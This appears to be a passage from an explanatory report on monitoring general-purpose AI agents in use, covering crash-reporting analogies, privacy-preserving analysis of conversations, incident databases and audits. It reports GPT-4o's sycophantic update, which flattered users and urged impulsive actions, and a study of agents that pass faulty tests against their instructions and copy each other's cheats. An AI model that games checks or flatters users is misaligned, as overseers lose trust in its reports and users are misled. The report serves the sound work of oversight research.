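NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes under an order it first issued in 2021. It issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. That version took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order applies if an automated driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended.

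A company must report a crash within five days of learning that the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. It has until the middle of the following month to report most other crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue collecting the reports and estimated that about 110 companies would file a total of 9,574 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

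The order also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays responsible. For cars with these systems, the 2025 version no longer requires a crash report solely because a vehicle needed a tow, a change that Consumer Reports criticized. Makers may not hear of such crashes anyway, since customers own the cars and some models send back little data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

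The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does. According to NHTSA (2026), when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, the company told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later. A car that drives past a stop arm and hits nobody doesn't trigger a report, though the agency can still investigate, as it did with the school buses.

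Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from their crash reports to NHTSA alone. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential, including whether the car was within its operating conditions. That information would help outsiders tell whether a crash happened in a situation the company had prepared for or one it had meant to avoid.

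Even so, robotaxi companies can all measure exposure in miles, and their cars' sensors can register an impact. Do general-purpose agents have a common unit of exposure and a harm that sensors can register?

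## Monitoring general-purpose agents in use

General-purpose agents have neither a standard unit of activity nor failures that are reliably easy to detect. A mile is a similar amount of driving for every robotaxi company, but an agent's tasks can range from a grocery order to a house move. Sensors can detect a collision, while a duplicate payment looks like any other payment to the computers that handle it. Someone has to recognize the mistake before it can be counted, and each person or company involved has only part of the record.

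### Who can see a mistaken payment

Three companies might be behind the agent that paid the builder after the user's husband had already done so: one that trained the model, a second that built the agent app on top of it, and a third that runs the connector to the user's bank.

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that the app sends to the model at each step | Which steps belong to one task, whether the payment went through |
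| Application company | The standing instruction, the agent's memory and every step | The husband's payment |
| Tool provider | Payee, amount and time | Why the agent paid |
| Employer, if the user connects a work account | Activity in that account | Activity in her personal accounts |
| User | That the job is finished, and whatever her husband mentions | What the agent read before it paid |

Only the builder's records show both payments, and none of these parties normally has access to them.

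As a model developer, Anthropic sells access to its models to companies that build their own agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that it has no reliable way to link those companies' separate requests into sessions. It can't tell whether a trade its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. It can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own programming agent. A company that makes both the model and the app, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI does with Dots, falls under both of the first two rows of the table.

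A model that runs on the user's own computer may send nothing to its developer. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the parameters for anyone to download. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said such models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract. Employees who use personal AI accounts for work create a similar monitoring gap for their employers.

The tools may still leave a record, since a bank logs a payment whichever model ordered it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein proposes that regulators monitor tools as well as what models write. That could cover some agents whose developers can't see what they do,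 but the payment tool's records still wouldn't show that the husband had already paid.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, cited earlier for its general case for monitoring, is mainly a catalog of obstacles. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- Operations: whether the service stays available
- Human factors: how people use and understand the system
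- Security: attacks and misuse
- Compliance: laws and other rules
- Large-scale impacts: effects on society

Human factors got more attention in the three workshops than in the 87 papers, while security got more in the papers. The study suggests that researchers may have neglected human factors. That would be a serious gap for personal agents, since the double payment happened partly because two people shared the bills.

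The right measurements depend on the use, so it is hard to build one monitoring tool for every use. A hospital might count missed cases of patients deteriorating, while a payment agent's maker should count duplicate payments. Participants also lacked agreed standards for what to measure and what to do when a measurement looks odd. Logs are often scattered across many servers, and the companies that develop, host and supply a system each have only part of the information. Combining the logs could expose users' private information.

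The report draws on practitioners' accounts and research literature, so it can't show how many failures go undetected because of these obstacles. Its workshops took place in April and May 2025, and its literature search ended that June, more than a year before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots.

### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

An application company may store millions of conversations, far more than its staff could read, and most users wouldn't want them to try. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models. It works as follows:

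1. A language model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user requested, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. The software discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
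5. The software arranges the remaining groups into broad and narrow topics for analysts to explore.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. In an audit that started from 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information. But there were fewer descriptions than conversations. If there were 100, finding no leaks would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), is about extracting private information from this kind of summary.

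The minimum group size protects users but also hides rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If one conversation in 100,000 mentions a duplicate payment, a sample of a million would contain about ten, and the software would discard the group. The company would need about five million conversations to reach 50, even if the software grouped all the relevant conversations together. That would cost only about $2,400 at the published price, so money isn't the main obstacle.

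For safety investigations, Anthropic gives users less privacy in order to get more detail. It drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it lets a few authorized employees trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts generating material for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Clio also analyzes only what appears in a conversation. It could find the double payment if the user complained about it to the agent, but not if she complained to the builder. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't prove that a behavior never happens and is a poor way to find a single extreme case.

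### What studies of agent use have measured

In a 2026 study, Anthropic applied this kind of analysis to 998,481 *tool calls*, the individual actions that agents take through software tools. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgments from limited context, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a mistake. A rate of 0.8% would still mean 800,000 irreversible actions a day if agents took 100 million.

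People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for programmers, but someone whose agent pays a bill overnight has no chance to interrupt it.

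These figures still don't provide a good unit of exposure. Anthropic notes that counting tool calls gives too much weight to tasks with many steps. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a public dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, the average session had 45.6 tool calls. An agent that spoils one task in ten would make about 0.2 mistakes per 100 calls if its tasks were that long, but two per 100 if they took five calls each. A later Anthropic study counts sessions instead, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but it covers only Claude Code. For a personal agent, it makes more sense to count each kind of consequential action separately, for example by measuring duplicate payments per million payments.

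### When users like a worse model

Companies can easily collect users' ratings, but ratings can improve while a system gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

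The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' unease. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, recognized the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

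People often like being agreed with, so a larger trial with the same ratings would probably have produced the same misleading result with more precision. A staged release only works if the company uses measures that can reveal the problem.

Users may rate an agent long before they discover its mistakes. For example, an update might stop an agent from asking about unusual invoices. Of 1,000 users who would have received a question, 990 might save a minute and ten might pay a bill twice. If the app asks for a rating right after the payment, all 1,000 may rate the agent highly. The company would learn more by asking a sample of users a month later or by counting refunds.

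OpenAI said it would start treating behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was its testers' judgment and user trials looked good. This should help with faults that a tester can notice in conversation, but a tester with an ordinary test account would be less likely to notice one that appears only in households where two people pay the bills.

### When a log can support a safety claim

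Refunds are better evidence than ratings, but companies could still misuse them in comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. Its main case is automated driving in California, where companies had to report how often the automated system disengaged in their test cars. The companies drove different routes under different conditions, so fewer disengagements didn't prove that a car was safer.

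The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose Company A recorded 40 refunds for duplicate payments last month and Company B recorded 100, and A advertises its agent as safer. The comparison could fail in each of the ways that Lin and colleagues describe:

| Possible mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The count doesn't measure what the claim is about | Duplicate payments leave out payments to the wrong person |
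| The amount of use differs | A's agent made 200,000 payments and B's made a million |
| The conditions differ | Most of A's users live alone |
| The companies detect different shares of failures | B's users can report a mistake with one tap, while A's have to write an email |
| Nobody independent can check | A chose the definition and keeps the data |

Adjusting for the number of payments alone reverses the result, because A had 200 refunds per million payments and B had 100. Adjusting for the other differences could reverse it again.

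Lin and colleagues want evaluators to settle these points in what they call an *evaluation contract* before interpreting the data. They also want companies to decide before release what to record, since it may be impossible to reconstruct the number of payments later. They recommend outside replication where possible, because the company with the most complete records usually has an interest in the result.

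Their paper is a conceptual argument based on one industry, and they haven't tried the contract on agents. But it suggests that operational logs can most easily support claims comparing a company's own agent before and after an update. With the same users and the same reporting button, most of the mismatches disappear. Comparing two companies' agents requires much more agreement in advance.

### Changes that should trigger a new check

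Even a well-supported claim can go out of date. Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a new evaluation as an open question. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to validating agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 about behavior. They recommend stating in advance which changes would invalidate an earlier result. Their review covers changes to models, memory, tools and workload. Changes to permissions should be included too, because permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do.

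| Change | Example | Who knows first | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model treats a corrected invoice as a separate bill | Model developer | Rerun the full set of tests, then compare failure rates in use |
| Memory | An instruction from spring still applies in autumn | Application company | Ask the user to confirm old instructions |
| Tool interface | A connector starts giving amounts in cents instead of dollars | Tool provider | Test the connector with the agent before switching over |
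| Permissions | The user raises the spending limit from $500 to $5,000 | User and application company | Ask for approval of the first few larger payments |
| Workload | A user who ordered groceries starts running a business | User | Check whether the tests covered the new tasks |

Often one party learns of a change and another should run the check. If a tool provider switches amounts from dollars to cents without announcing it, the application company may find out when an agent tries to pay $9,000 for a $90 bill.

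Not every change needs a full evaluation in every account. If each of ten million users has ten connectors that change monthly, there will be 1.2 billion connector changes a year. But if those users share 1,000 connectors, there are only 12,000 new versions a year to test. Memory and permissions differ between accounts, so the app has to check those itself in each one.

Mirto and colleagues also warn that old test results become a poor baseline as models, memory and surroundings change. Rerunning last year's tests could show that the agent still handles last year's invoices without testing it on the kind that builders send now. Recent evidence can be wrong too, so a test result's date alone doesn't establish that it is reliable.

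### Failures that spread between agents

Most of the error bounds in earlier sections assume that failures at different sites are independent. That assumption fails when copies of one model share a fault, and it can also fail when agents see each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

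In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% cheated. In the next, agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic system had labeled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

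Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' programs. One agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they warned others.

These results come only from programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but a fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated just slightly more than usual (39% compared with 32%). In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

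Different families' personal agents normally share no record, so the experiments don't suggest that one household's double payment would cause another's. But a company could link its agents by saving "successful" tasks in a library that they all consult. If the agent marked the second payment to the builder as a success, other agents might copy the routine that led to it. Agents that work on the same files in an office already share a record.

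Even weak correlation between agents greatly reduces how much information a large group provides. If the correlation in a network were 0.05, 256 agents would have a design effect of 13.75 and be about as informative as 19 independent ones. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this problem. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

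### Incident databases and user reports

Several public databases collect AI failures, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria and that the term "AI incident" has no settled definition. A workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

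This can badly distort the totals. Suppose reporters cover half of all injuries from home robots but only one in 100,000 duplicate payments. Twenty injuries would produce ten database entries, while 100,000 duplicate payments would produce one. An error that costs 10,000 households $50 each does $500,000 of damage, but it may never appear because no single case is newsworthy. Engineers planning tests should read the databases to learn which kinds of failure can happen, but the databases, like the FDA's MAUDE, can't provide failure rates.

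User reports can cover smaller failures, but participants told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Some users don't know they can report a problem, and even specialists at the workshops were unsure where to report bad model behavior as opposed to a security flaw. Legal duties like the EU's to report serious incidents would not cover most duplicate payments.

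An application company could make each user report more useful by attaching facts the user can't see. When someone reports a wrong payment, the app could add the model version, the connectors involved and the instruction the agent was following. An engineer could then check whether the reports came mostly from one version or from accounts with old standing instructions. The company should ask the user's permission first, because these details may reveal what the user bought and from whom.

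### Identifiers, shared logs and outside audits

An *agent identifier* is a label that accompanies an agent's actions from one service to another. If the agent had attached a task number to the builder's payment, the app company and the payment provider could both have recorded the number, and an investigator could later have matched their records. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, a standard way to give one online service limited access to another, so that agents have their own credentials.

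A malicious user can remove some identifiers, such as watermarks in text. An identifier can also expose someone, even without a name, when combined with times and details of what the agent did. For example, a colleague might recognize a patient from a payment to a fertility clinic at 9:14 on a Tuesday.

Shared logs would let outsiders look for patterns that no company has noticed. *AgentLogs* contains about 28.5 million tool calls, which researchers can study without asking the companies that made the agents. It doesn't identify the model in 25.3% of sessions, so a comparison between models would have to leave those sessions out. Logs from public coding projects are also much easier to share than people's email and bank records. The law may forbid companies from sharing personal data without consent, and contracts with business customers can forbid it too.

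Companies also object that logs would reveal trade secrets, and that they would be expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks. Storing the logs would probably cost less than reviewing them. If agents take 100 million actions a day and each takes five kilobytes to log, the logs grow by 500 gigabytes a day, which is manageable for a large company. Checking just one action in 10,000 by hand would take 100 reviewers who each check 100 actions a day.

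Outside auditors could examine the records without making them public. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares what different auditors can usually see. A company's own teams can inspect everything about the model, while trusted outside firms get partial access and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and users can usually study only the model's inputs and outputs, but they may encounter behavior that the company's tests missed.

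Even when an auditor has access to a system, the auditor and the company can still disagree about what counts as a mistake. Vadlamani and colleagues describe such a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the program was fair by a different standard, under which a given risk score must mean the same thing for each group. An audit of a payment agent could reach a similar impasse, so the auditor and the company should agree on what counts as a mistake before the audit begins.

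As a compromise, companies could share counts instead of logs, much as hospitals do in federated evaluation. Each company would publish its number of payments and confirmed duplicates for each model version, using common definitions. This would avoid most of the privacy problem and reveal fewer trade secrets, though companies might still object to disclosing their payment volumes.

An auditor would need to check that the counts were complete. If the auditor examined 3,000 randomly chosen payments, with the users' consent, and found no unrecorded duplicates, up to about 0.1% of payments could still be unrecorded duplicates. The auditor could find more by checking corrected invoices for finished jobs and asking payees, such as the builder, whether anyone had already paid.
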